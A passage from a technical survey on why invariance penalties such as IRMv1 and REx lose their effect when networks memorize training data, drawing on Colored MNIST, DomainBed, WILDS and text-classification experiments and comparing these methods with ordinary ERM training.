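The last row is the maximum-margin classifier. It gives colour about twice the weight of the digit. On a new image it follows colour whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy falls to 10% in the test environment. The calculation uses only the pooled data, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the difference between the 90% and 80% environments does not affect the result.

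The theorem describes the minimizers of an objective, which gradient descent might not find. Wald and colleagues explain that the usual proofs about gradient descent don't carry over because the IRMv1 penalty is not convex. But their simulations agree with the theorem. Unregularized IRMv1 found a separator very close to the maximum-margin one, and so did REx. In high dimensions, the robust accuracy of IRMv1 was essentially the same as that of ERM.

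### Weighting the examples

Theory about gradient descent itself is more developed for importance weighting, a simpler correction that multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight. REx is closely related to it. With m environments and an average loss R̄, the gradient of the REx objective is

Σₑ [1 + (2β/m)(Rᵉ − R̄)] · ∇Rᵉ

so each step of REx is a step of ERM with a different weight on each environment. As the losses approach zero, these weights all approach 1.

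Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether such weights affect fully trained networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, weighting one class by up to 256 times the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. Majority votes over nine runs agreed on 82% of the test images across different class weights. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%, though single runs are less stable than majority votes. A language model that they trained to detect paraphrases behaved similarly.

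Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent on separable data converges to the maximum-margin direction with or without weights on the examples. For instance, giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't change which separator has the largest margin. If the data are not separable, the weights do change the solution.

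Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, allow the example weights to change during training. This covers group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. For linear regression with squared error, they prove that all weighting schemes that reach zero loss from the same starting point arrive at the same solution if the training inputs are linearly independent. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the model's parameters, so the total change is a weighted sum of the inputs, and exactly one such sum fits all the labels. For a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5, training from zero can only move the parameters along the direction (1, 2), so if it reaches zero loss, it ends at (1, 2) whatever the size of its steps.

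This reasoning extends to the invariance penalties. In a linear model, REx and the scalar form of IRMv1 depend on the weights only through the predictions for the training examples, so their gradients are also sums of training inputs. If training with either penalty reaches zero squared error, it ends at the same weights as ERM from the same starting point, regardless of what the penalty did earlier in training.

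Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks trained with squared error, because such networks behave almost like linear models throughout training. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted and ERM networks' predictions shrinks to zero. The proof requires a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive values. Ordinary networks can change their internal features much more than very wide ones, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may not apply to them. A penalty might therefore have a lasting effect on an ordinary network's features even if it has none in the linear case.

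Weak regularization doesn't restore the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularized wide network still has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. Regularization must therefore noticeably worsen the fit before the weights matter. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern for IRMv1 with 10,000 training images. Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered training accuracy from 86.39% to 65.29% and raised test accuracy from 35.60% to 49.78%. Byrd and Lipton also found that weight decay restored part of the effect of importance weights, while dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on the amount of weight decay, which has no obvious connection to the importance weights.

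### Training that stops before the limit

Real training runs end long before the limit. Xu and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves their bound. The example weights affect the constant in this bound, so they can still change a model trained for a realistic time.

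Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early period by training a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to separate the two large classes by step 40, the large classes from the small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other at step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all four classes together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network trained with the ordinary loss learns distinctions between large classes faster than those between small classes, by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance. Suitable weights remove this difference, but training with either loss still converges to the same final outputs.

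Their experiment concerns rare classes, not spurious features, but it suggests how an invariance penalty could help even though it doesn't change the solution that training converges to. The penalty would have to influence the network before it memorizes the training data, and training would have to stop before the benefit disappeared.

### Losses that change the limit

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that weights become useless because of the exponential tail of the loss, not because of interpolation itself. For large margins the logistic loss is about e^(−t), and multiplying it by a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 100, or about 4.6. When margins are in the thousands, 4.6 makes almost no difference. Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail with one that decays as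 a power of the margin, such as 1/t. Multiplying 1/t by 100 is the same as dividing the margin by 100, which matters equally at every scale. They prove that gradient descent on a linear classifier then converges to a direction that depends on the weights.

They tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blonde from dark hair. Hair colour was correlated with gender in the training set, and the smallest of the four combinations had only 33 images. The test set contained equal numbers of each combination.

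| Training | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit, no weights | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| Full fit, standard weights | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Full fit, squared weights | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Stopped early, standard weights | 84.9% | 84.0% |
| Stopped early, squared weights | 85.1% | 85.9% |

As the theory predicts, the weights had almost no effect on fully fitted networks trained with cross-entropy but a clear effect on those trained with the polynomial-tailed loss. Early stopping improved accuracy more than changing the loss did. After tuning, the polynomial-tailed loss raised accuracy on the worst group from 43.1% to 53.3%. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size raised it to 72.1%, although with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

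A polynomial tail would make the IRMv1 penalty shrink more slowly, but the penalty still wouldn't change which solution training approaches. If the loss is 1/t and every margin is t, the penalty is (t · 1/t²)² = 1/t². At a margin of 10, a weight of 10,000 gives a penalty of 100, compared with 0.002 for the logistic loss. But doubling a linear classifier's weights halves this loss and quarters the penalty. For any fixed penalty weight, the loss alone eventually determines the best direction, so IRMv1 and ERM again have the same limit. The same is true of REx, because halving all the losses also quarters their variance. A polynomial tail lets fixed example weights affect the limit, but these invariance penalties still don't.

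### Where a network stores the exceptions

In the maximum-margin solution for Colored MNIST, the amount of memorization differs greatly between examples. An image needs a correction of only 0.11 from its own feature when its digit and colour both agree with its label, 1.31 when only the digit agrees, and 1.89 when neither does. Most of the memorization therefore corrects the minority of examples that the shared features get wrong.

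In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar inside a real image network. They used the Waterbirds dataset, where the minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. They switched off up to three of the network's channels, choosing those with the largest gradients or weights. A channel is a group of units that computes one feature across the whole image. When the researchers chose channels by gradient, training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points on the minority groups, but by at most 2.15 on the majority groups. Accuracy on minority test images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that the network used these channels to recognize particular training images. When the researchers repeated the search layer by layer, they found such channels in several early layers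 as well as the last few.

This network was far from interpolating its training data. Before You and colleagues switched anything off, it correctly classified only 47.83% and 69.64% of the training images in the two minority groups. Its test accuracy on these groups was about 12 percentage points lower than its training accuracy, while the gap for the majority groups was less than 1.5 points. The experiment is therefore evidence about partial memorization, and the results for nearly perfect fit don't apply to this network.

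You and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to produce similar features with and without the critical channels. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.87 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA. Their procedure also changed the loss function and emphasized difficult examples more, so we can't attribute the gain to reduced memorization alone.

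## Measurements of the penalty falling to zero while spurious features remain

If memorization disables invariance penalties, the penalty should fall to zero during training while the network still relies on the spurious feature. Results in new environments should also get worse as the network gets wider or the training set gets smaller, because both changes make memorization easier.

These observations could also have other causes. A network that uses only invariant features also has a penalty near zero, and almost any method does worse with less data. The experiments therefore need a separate measure of reliance on the spurious feature, as well as comparison networks trained without an invariance penalty under the same changes in width and data. Lin and colleagues provide both for Colored MNIST.

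### The non-invariant indicator

To measure reliance on colour, Lin and colleagues recolour the test images. They swap red and green in each image, leave the digit alone, and check whether the network's prediction changes. The non-invariant indicator is the share of test images for which it does:

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(sᵢ, cᵢ) ≠ f(sᵢ, c̄ᵢ)]

Here f is the network, sᵢ is the shape of the digit in image i, cᵢ is its colour and c̄ᵢ is the other colour. The bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. A predictor that uses only colour scores 100%. A predictor that uses only shape scores 0%, but so does a network that gives the same answer for every image, so a low indicator doesn't imply good predictions.

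On the test images, colour alone gives the correct label 10% of the time and the digit alone 75%. If a network follows colour on a share q of these images and reads the digit perfectly on the rest, its test accuracy is 0.10q + 0.75(1 − q). An indicator of 65% therefore corresponds to a test accuracy of about 33%, and an indicator of 30% to about 56%.

### Ordinary training with the penalty only measured

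Lin and colleagues first trained networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 images. The networks had three layers, with 64 to 1,024 units per hidden layer. They computed the REx penalty at every step but left it out of the training objective, so any fall in the penalty came from fitting the data alone.

The randomly initialized network ignored colour, and both the penalty and the indicator were low. The network soon learned to use colour, and both rose. It then began to use the digit as well, and the indicator fell somewhat before levelling off. When the network finally memorized its training images, the penalty fell to zero, but the indicator stayed at 60–70%. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer images.

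The penalties in these plots are at most about 0.01, which is plausible for a network that relies on colour. With cross-entropy, the best colour-only predictor for the pooled environments has a population REx penalty of about 0.0075. A network that relies on colour could plausibly reach the final penalty of zero only by memorizing its training data.

The researchers repeated the measurement for the IRMv1 penalty with 5,000 and 10,000 images. The penalty again fell to zero, and the indicator stayed at 70–80%. The indicator was about ten points higher this time, but the choice of penalty cannot explain this because neither penalty was part of the objective. The difference must come from the amount of data or from other variation between runs, so small differences in the indicator mean little.

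### Training with the penalty applied

Lin and colleagues then trained networks with IRMv1, REx and InvRat, again on 10,000 and 20,000 images. All three penalties fell to zero, and the indicator ended at 20–40%.

ERM left the indicator at 60% or more, so the penalties had a lasting effect. This is consistent with a penalty influencing the network early in training, before memorization removes that influence. In their standard setup for Colored MNIST, the penalty enters at step 200 of 1,500. But the final training penalty was zero with or without this early effect, so a researcher cannot use it to determine whether the indicator is 20% or 80%.

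### Smaller training sets

The next experiment kept the width at 390 and varied the number of training images. The last column of the table is for a network trained with ERM on images without the spurious colour. It shows how much accuracy a network loses from having fewer training digits alone.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | InvRat | REx | ERM without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80% | 67.45% | 66.35% | 69.12% | 72.45% |
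| 40,000 | 11.03% | 65.25% | 66.61% | 69.10% | 71.61% |
| 30,000 | 11.08% | 63.46% | 61.05% | 66.94% | 70.19% |
| 20,000 | 13.58% | 58.67% | 57.25% | 63.35% | 69.45% |
| 15,000 | 16.22% | 49.51% | 50.04% | 56.50% | 68.11% |
| 10,000 | 18.20% | 35.60% | 34.28% | 43.17% | 66.99% |
| 5,000 | 21.04% | 26.19% | 25.42% | 32.55% | 64.15% |

With 5,000 training images instead of 50,000, IRMv1's test accuracy was 41 percentage points lower, while that of the network trained without colour was only 8 points lower. Poorer digit recognition therefore doesn't explain most of IRMv1's decline. IRMv1's advantage over ERM shrank from 57 points to 5, as expected if the penalty no longer differs between models once they memorize their training data.

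ERM's accuracy rose as the data shrank, probably because memorization made its predictions on new images less consistent, so they followed colour less often. By the formula above, its accuracy of 13.58% with 20,000 images corresponds to an indicator of about 94%, well above the 60–70% in the training curves. The curves extend to 3,000 steps, while the accuracies come from networks trained for 1,500, so the two sets of results may come from different stages of training.

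Scarce data can harm these methods without any memorization. In a second experiment in the same paper, Lin and colleagues fitted a linear model with two invariant and two spurious inputs. A model with four inputs cannot memorize 500 noisy labels, yet reducing the data from 5,000 examples to 500 raised IRMv1's test error from 2.15 to 13.75 and InvRat's from 2.25 to 13.66. With 5,000 examples, ERM's error was 28.40, and that of a model without the spurious inputs was 0.97.

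Sampling error is a likely reason. Invariance methods depend on differences between environments, which are hard to measure accurately from a small sample. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for a linear model with Gaussian data. When the label shifts the spurious features by different amounts in different environments, the number of examples needed to find the invariant features is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ.

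Sampling error and memorization could therefore both contribute to the decline in the table. Varying the network's width helps separate the two effects, because a wider network can memorize more but trains on the same data.

### Wider networks on the same data

With 10,000 images, Lin and colleagues found that REx's test accuracy fell from 55.2% at width 64 to 32.4% at width 1,024. Zhou and colleagues give more detailed results for six widths and two sample sizes. Their networks have 392 inputs and two hidden layers of width h, for a total of 392h + h² + h weights.

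| Width | Weights | ERM, 50,000 images | IRMv1, 50,000 | REx, 50,000 | ERM, 20,000 images | IRMv1, 20,000 | REx, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29,000 | 14.87% | 59.80% | 58.38% | 23.50% | 55.62% | 51.90% |
| 160 | 88,000 | 20.16% | 68.50% | 68.75% | 25.56% | 62.42% | 62.51% |
| 256 | 166,000 | 21.27% | 66.09% | 69.46% | 24.32% | 53.62% | 62.57% |
| 390 | 305,000 | 22.44% | 63.24% | 68.84% | 25.38% | 47.28% | 56.09% |
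| 512 | 463,000 | 22.85% | 61.86% | 62.38% | 24.76% | 45.73% | 52.08% |
| 640 | 661,000 | 22.57% | 60.21% | 59.11% | 24.83% | 36.80% | 47.43% |

With 50,000 images, IRMv1 peaked at 68.50% at width 160 and fell to 60.21% at width 640. ERM did not decline over the same range, and a network trained without colour improved from 72.94% to 74.52%. Extra width therefore harmed the invariance method without harming digit recognition. With 20,000 images, IRMv1 fell by about 26 points over the same increase in width, instead of 8. Memorization would produce this pattern, since a smaller training set is easier to memorize.

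The narrowest networks also did worse than those of width 160, which memorization doesn't explain. Zhou and colleagues argue that small networks are harder to train and can get stuck in poor solutions. The number of weights alone also doesn't predict when accuracy will fall. At width 160 the network already has more weights than training images, yet IRMv1 performs best there. A network with enough parameters to memorize the data may not do so in a limited training run with weight decay.

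Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the features of an IRMv1 network of width 640, trained on 50,000 images, still encoded colour. They created new images in which colour was unrelated to the label and trained a small second network to predict colour from the first network's features. It predicted colour correctly on 89.2% of test images, compared with 50% for guessing. The features therefore still encoded colour, although this test doesn't measure how much the classifier used it.

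### Differences between the two papers

The same method gives different results in the two papers, even at the same width and sample size.

| Method at width 390 | Lin and colleagues, 50,000 images | Zhou and colleagues, 50,000 images | Lin and colleagues, 20,000 images | Zhou and colleagues, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80% | 22.44% | 13.58% | 25.38% |
| IRMv1 | 67.45% | 63.24% | 58.67% | 47.28% |
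| REx | 69.12% | 68.84% | 63.35% | 56.09% |
| ERM without colour | 72.45% | 73.01% | 69.45% | 69.97% |

The results for networks trained without colour differ by at most a percentage point, so the digit task was about equally hard in both papers. But IRMv1's results with 20,000 images differ by 11 points between the papers, which is more than it lost from extra width with 50,000. Both papers use the same optimizer, initial learning rate and penalty weight, but Zhou and colleagues gradually lower the learning rate, and Lin and colleagues describe larger input images. Comparisons within each paper are therefore safer than comparisons between them.

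The papers also share two authors, Yong Lin and Tong Zhang, so the papers' agreement about the direction of the effect is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Using training accuracy to detect memorization

Low test accuracy on Colored MNIST could come from using colour, memorizing the training data, or both. Training accuracy helps distinguish these causes, because a network that has not memorized the data cannot exceed 75% training accuracy if it uses only the digit, or 85% if it uses colour.

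The IRMv1 network trained on 10,000 images without weight decay reached 95.21% training accuracy, well above both ceilings. If it relied on colour, it must have memorized about two thirds of the training images on which colour disagrees with the label. If it relied on the digit, it must have memorized about four fifths of the images with flipped labels. Its low test accuracy suggests that it relied mostly on colour.

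With the usual weight decay, training accuracy was only slightly above 85%, though the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Stopping this run early gave 84.20% on the training set and 41.92% on the test set. A training accuracy between 75% and 85% is ambiguous because a network could reach 84%, for example, by following colour without memorizing anything, or by following the digit and memorizing just over a third of the flipped labels. With weight decay of 0.1, a hundred times the usual amount, both accuracies were close to 50%, so the network was essentially guessing.

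Zhou and colleagues report training accuracy at every width for Full Colored MNIST, which has ten digit classes and ten colours. They replace 20% of the labels with wrong ones, and colour agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. Predicting from the digit alone therefore gives 80% training accuracy, and predicting from colour alone gives about 85%. If the wrong labels and colours are spread evenly over the other classes, a network that is not given each image's environment cannot exceed that 85% by combining the two features.

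| Width | IRMv1 training | IRMv1 test | REx training | REx test | ERM training | ERM test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77.04% | 56.36% | 72.87% | 46.08% | 84.41% | 25.25% |
| 160 | 78.15% | 63.36% | 66.54% | 55.59% | 85.21% | 26.27% |
| 256 | 80.54% | 64.97% | 76.18% | 60.22% | 85.61% | 27.50% |
| 390 | 83.46% | 60.62% | 79.74% | 62.83% | 86.31% | 27.67% |
| 512 | 86.33% | 59.75% | 83.42% | 64.18% | 86.70% | 27.93% |
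| 640 | 89.75% | 57.51% | 85.93% | 60.96% | 86.94% | 28.10% |

IRMv1 had its best test accuracy at width 256, where its training accuracy was close to the 80% achievable from the digit alone. In wider networks, training accuracy rose and test accuracy fell. The training accuracy of 83.46% at width 390 doesn't establish whether the network memorized any labels, but at widths 512 and 640 it must have memorized some. REx's test accuracy peaked at width 512 and declined only when its training accuracy passed 85%.

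ERM's training accuracy stayed close to the maximum achievable from colour alone at every width, so its poor test accuracy comes mainly from using colour rather than memorization. At width 640, the IRMv1 network fitted its training set better than the ERM network, even though its objective included an extra penalty. This is likely because a large penalty weight favours confident memorization.

### Larger networks and composite images

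*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models* (Lin, Lian and Zhang, 2021) compared two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50. Each image combined a photograph, which determined the label, with a handwritten digit, the spurious feature. The digit agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in testing. Ten percent of the labels were noisy.

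| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 ± 0.4% | 38.1 ± 0.8% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.4% | 43.3 ± 12.5% |
| REx | 52.5 ± 2.2% | 51.1 ± 2.2% |
| InvRat, version EB | 77.6 ± 2.0% | 68.5 ± 3.6% |
| InvRat, version EC | 75.8 ± 1.2% | 81.2 ± 1.3% |

IRMv1 lost almost all of its advantage over ERM in the larger network, although its runs varied widely, with a spread of 12.5 points. REx hardly changed, and one version of InvRat improved. When Lin, Lian and Zhang used four training environments, IRMv1 scored only 1.8 points lower in the larger network, and the same version of InvRat improved again, from 73.4% to 77.9%.

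A perfect fit makes both InvRat's and IRMv1's penalties vanish, so the theory alone doesn't predict that one would fail and the other improve. Both networks have millions of parameters and may be able to memorize the training set, so the results could depend more on how each method behaves before memorization, or on how hard each network is to train, than on the difference in capacity.

### Experimental settings that could exaggerate the effect

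Memorization is easy to detect on Colored MNIST, but it may also be unusually harmful there. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so memorizing them can reduce the training loss substantially, and colour is a very simple feature to learn. A dataset with cleaner labels and a less obvious spurious feature could show a smaller effect.

Lin and colleagues average each result over only three random seeds, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the large declines, which recur across methods, widths and sample sizes.

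They also report accuracy at the last training step, when the network has had the most time to memorize. With 10,000 images, early stopping raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 35.60% to 41.92%, so late reporting accounts for only a small part of its decline from 67.45%. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) chooses models more favourably, selecting the Colored MNIST model for which the lower of the training and test scores is highest. This avoids models that memorize at the expense of test accuracy, but it uses the test environment for selection.

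Lin and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 10,000 because results changed little above 1,000. Smaller weights can matter, though. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, the weight that most reduced reliance on a spurious cue did not give the best accuracy.

### An independent test

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) provides independent evidence from ResNet-18 models trained on the standard 50,000 Colored MNIST images with a penalty weight of one million. Over the last 50 epochs, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero. IRMv1 reached 64.7% test accuracy, less than either of two modified penalties that did not fall as far, the better of which reached 68.1%.

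This is consistent with the penalty no longer reflecting the remaining problem, but it is weaker evidence than the recolouring experiments because a network that used only the digit would also have a penalty near zero. Even if using colour caused IRMv1's whole shortfall from 75%, its indicator would be only about 16% by the formula above, and misreading digits probably caused some of the shortfall.

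Yoshida and Slavakis also compared ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million parameters, with a three-layer network of about 0.3 million. IRMv1's test accuracy was 64.7 ± 0.5% in the large network and 65.7 ± 1.6% in the small one. This roughly fortyfold increase in size had no clear effect, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that a much smaller increase lowered accuracy by 8 points.

The two results may still be compatible. Yoshida and Slavakis selected their models with validation data from the test environment, which favours models that memorization has harmed less. ResNet-18 is also a convolutional network, which suits images, so better digit recognition could have offset some of the harm. But their comparison casts doubt on whether network size alone predicts how badly an invariance penalty will fail.

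## Whether memorization explains why invariance methods match ordinary training on benchmarks

On Colored MNIST, an invariance penalty can fall to zero while the network still relies on colour. On more realistic data, researchers have often found that invariance methods do no better than ERM in new environments. Test accuracy alone cannot show whether memorization caused these results. To establish that, researchers also have to measure how closely the networks fitted their training data and what happened to the penalty.

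### Comparisons with ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test procedure for methods that train on several environments. The first version covered nine methods and seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings of every method. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. For most datasets they fine-tuned ResNet-50, which has more than 20 million parameters, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

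The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets under three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. Choosing with images from the test environment isn't possible in practice, but it shows roughly what a method could achieve.

| Settings chosen with | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| A left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
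| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point in any row, but some differences on individual datasets were large. Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On Colored MNIST, the two methods tied at about 52% when the researchers chose settings with training environments. When they chose with the test environment instead, IRM led by almost 12 points, with 70.2% to ERM's 58.5%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that choosing by validation accuracy favours models that use the spurious correlation, because validation images from the training environments also contain it.

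*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection whose environments differ naturally. IRMv1 had the worst average rank. It beat ERM on online comments, where its worst-group accuracy was 66.3% and ERM's was 56.0%. But on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, it scored 8.2% and ERM scored 29.9%.

More recently, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained on clinical notes and on hate-speech posts, each drawn from two sources. Positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the ratio was reversed in testing. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy on the worst group was 0.57 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. Discarding or repeating training examples until labels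 and sources were unrelated gave 0.65 and 0.64, respectively.

IRM did much better in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), which planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one version, neutral words such as "moon" and "sun" agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in testing. Across three kinds of cue and three datasets, IRM beat ERM in all nine tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On short biographies in which gender predicted profession, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% to 78.78%.

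These tests suit IRM because the researchers built the environments to vary in the strength of the cue. They also searched for the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy under the shifted test conditions. In that search, ERM beat IRM in all 12 settings where a hidden common cause linked the cue to the label, so the size of IRM's advantage depends heavily on the test's design.

The same paper summarizes a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how often a known bias appeared. Regrouping text into different environments barely changes how easily a network can memorize it, so memorization probably doesn't explain why the results differed.

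### Checking the memorization account against these results

If memorization caused the ties on realistic benchmarks, training accuracy should be near 100%, the penalty should be near zero at the end of training, and IRM should have a larger advantage with a smaller network or more data, as Lin and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found on Colored MNIST. But the comparisons on realistic data rely on accuracy on held-out examples, which does not measure how closely a network fitted its training set. Some of their results are still informative.

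In DomainBed, nearly every method tied with ERM. CORAL and MMD compare feature distributions, so a perfect fit need not make their penalties vanish. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, also tied, though it has no invariance penalty at all. An explanation that applies to every method is therefore more plausible than vanishing penalties, which would mainly explain IRM's result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to the data, because outside Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. If no feature's relation to the label changes, even a working invariance penalty has little to remove.

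Memorization is a poor explanation for cases where IRM did much worse than ERM. If memorization had made the penalty vanish, IRM would be expected to perform about as well as ERM, or to keep a small advantage from early training. IRM's 22-point deficit on RxRx1 suggests that the penalty was still strong enough to hurt performance.

The results of Tan and colleagues also don't look like those of fully fitted networks. Repeating examples has no effect on a linear classifier trained to the maximum-margin limit, but it raised accuracy by 7 points in their experiments. They kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which may have come from well before that limit. The result for linear classifiers also might not hold for their nonlinear networks.

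IRM has a separate difficulty with such data, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* explains using Bayes' theorem. Suppose 80% of notes at one hospital are positive and 20% at another, and a certain phrase appears in 80% of positive notes and 20% of negative ones at both. A note with the phrase is then positive 94% of the time at the first hospital and 50% at the second. The wording depends on the label in the same way at both hospitals, but the phrase fails the IRM condition because the chance that a note containing it is positive differs between them.

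The success of IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* fits the memorization account better. The researchers froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. With two classes, that classifier has 768 weights, far too few to memorize the roughly 16,000 labels they flipped at random in the book reviews. The penalty could therefore stay informative throughout training. However, the study doesn't test the account, because it doesn't compare the classifier with a network large enough to memorize. The paper names overparameterized models as a case where IRM may behave differently.

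### A penalty that is too weak, and one that conflicts with the loss

Chen and colleagues explain IRM's poor results without appealing to memorization. They argue that IRMv1 checks too weak a condition and that its penalty conflicts with the training loss. They treat the loss and the penalty as separate objectives. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one.

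A problem with two features and unlimited data illustrates the weak condition. The invariant feature differs from the label 10% of the time in both environments. The spurious feature differs from it 11% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The features and label are coded as +1 or −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the prediction is a times the invariant feature plus b times the spurious one. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero for exactly four predictors.

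| a | b | Total training loss | IRMv1 penalty | REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.338 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.662 | 0 | 0.0023 |

The predictor in the third row uses the spurious feature, but it has zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so its IRMv1 objective is lower at every penalty weight. It still gives every example the same label as the invariant feature would, so in this small problem the harm is to its confidence. REx separates the two predictors because the third predictor's loss differs between environments. Chen and colleagues prove that requiring both the IRMv1 and REx penalties to be zero recovers the invariant predictors in this family of two-feature problems.

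Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the fault to the form of IRMv1's condition. With squared error, it requires the average of output times label to equal the average squared output in each environment. Both averages can change between environments, so meeting the condition doesn't hold anything constant. They propose comparing the average of output times label directly between environments. In the example, this average is 0.8a + 0.78b in one environment and 0.8a + 0.2b in the other, which are equal only when b = 0. But this remedy is also vulnerable to memorization. If every output equals its label of +1 or −1, the product is 1 for every training example, so the averages are equal whatever features the network uses.

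The other half of Chen and colleagues' explanation is that researchers usually add the penalty to the loss with a fixed weight, which can rule out some Pareto optimal models. Suppose three models have losses of 1, 6 and 10 and penalties of 10, 6 and 1. The middle model is Pareto optimal and may be the one a researcher wants. With a weight of 1 the totals are 11, 12 and 11, and the middle model doesn't have the lowest total at any other weight either. Chen and colleagues' optimizer, PAIR, first trains with the ordinary loss and then adjusts the weights during training to keep the objectives near a chosen balance.

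PAIR, applied to the loss together with both penalties, had the best average rank on WILDS. It scored 28.8% on RxRx1, close to ERM and far above IRMv1's 8.2%. The same two penalties with fixed weights scored 28.7%, so the improvement over IRMv1 did not require the adaptive optimizer. On a version of Colored MNIST designed to expose the weakness of IRMv1's condition, IRMv1 reached 76.8% and PAIR 83.7%, but REx alone reached 82.9%. These results support the claim that IRMv1's condition is too weak more strongly than the claim that fixed weights are the problem.

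When a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss and the penalty are both zero, so PAIR has nothing to balance. Chen and colleagues also used the penalty values to choose among trained models, which raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment of DomainBed's Colored MNIST test from 9.9% to 24.2%. If those values came from the training data, the networks cannot all have memorized their training sets, because every penalty would then have been zero and could not have distinguished between them.

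### When a penalty removes a feature

A theory from August 2026 addresses what a working penalty does to the features a network learns. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang and colleagues borrow from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics, which describes how a magnet gains or loses its magnetization near a critical temperature. They study a feature whose coefficient β in the prediction is the product of two weights, one in each layer. At the end of training, its size is

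|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

where a measures how well the feature predicts the label, μ is the strength of weight decay, m is the curvature of the loss and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. A penalty of strength λ₂ acts on the square of one weight. A penalty of strength λ₄ acts on the square of the product β.

In one experiment, a = 0.5, μ = 0.2, m = 2.25 and γ = 1. Without any penalty, β is 0.133. Raising λ₂ to 1.05 removes the spurious feature completely. Raising λ₄ to 10 shrinks β to 0.024 and raising it to 100 shrinks β to 0.003, but no finite λ₄ brings β to zero. Penalties that match average features across environments act like the λ₂ penalty. For small β, IRMv1 acts like the λ₄ penalty, and so does REx when the environments start with equal losses. IRMv1 and REx can therefore leave a small amount of a spurious feature even when they work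 as designed.

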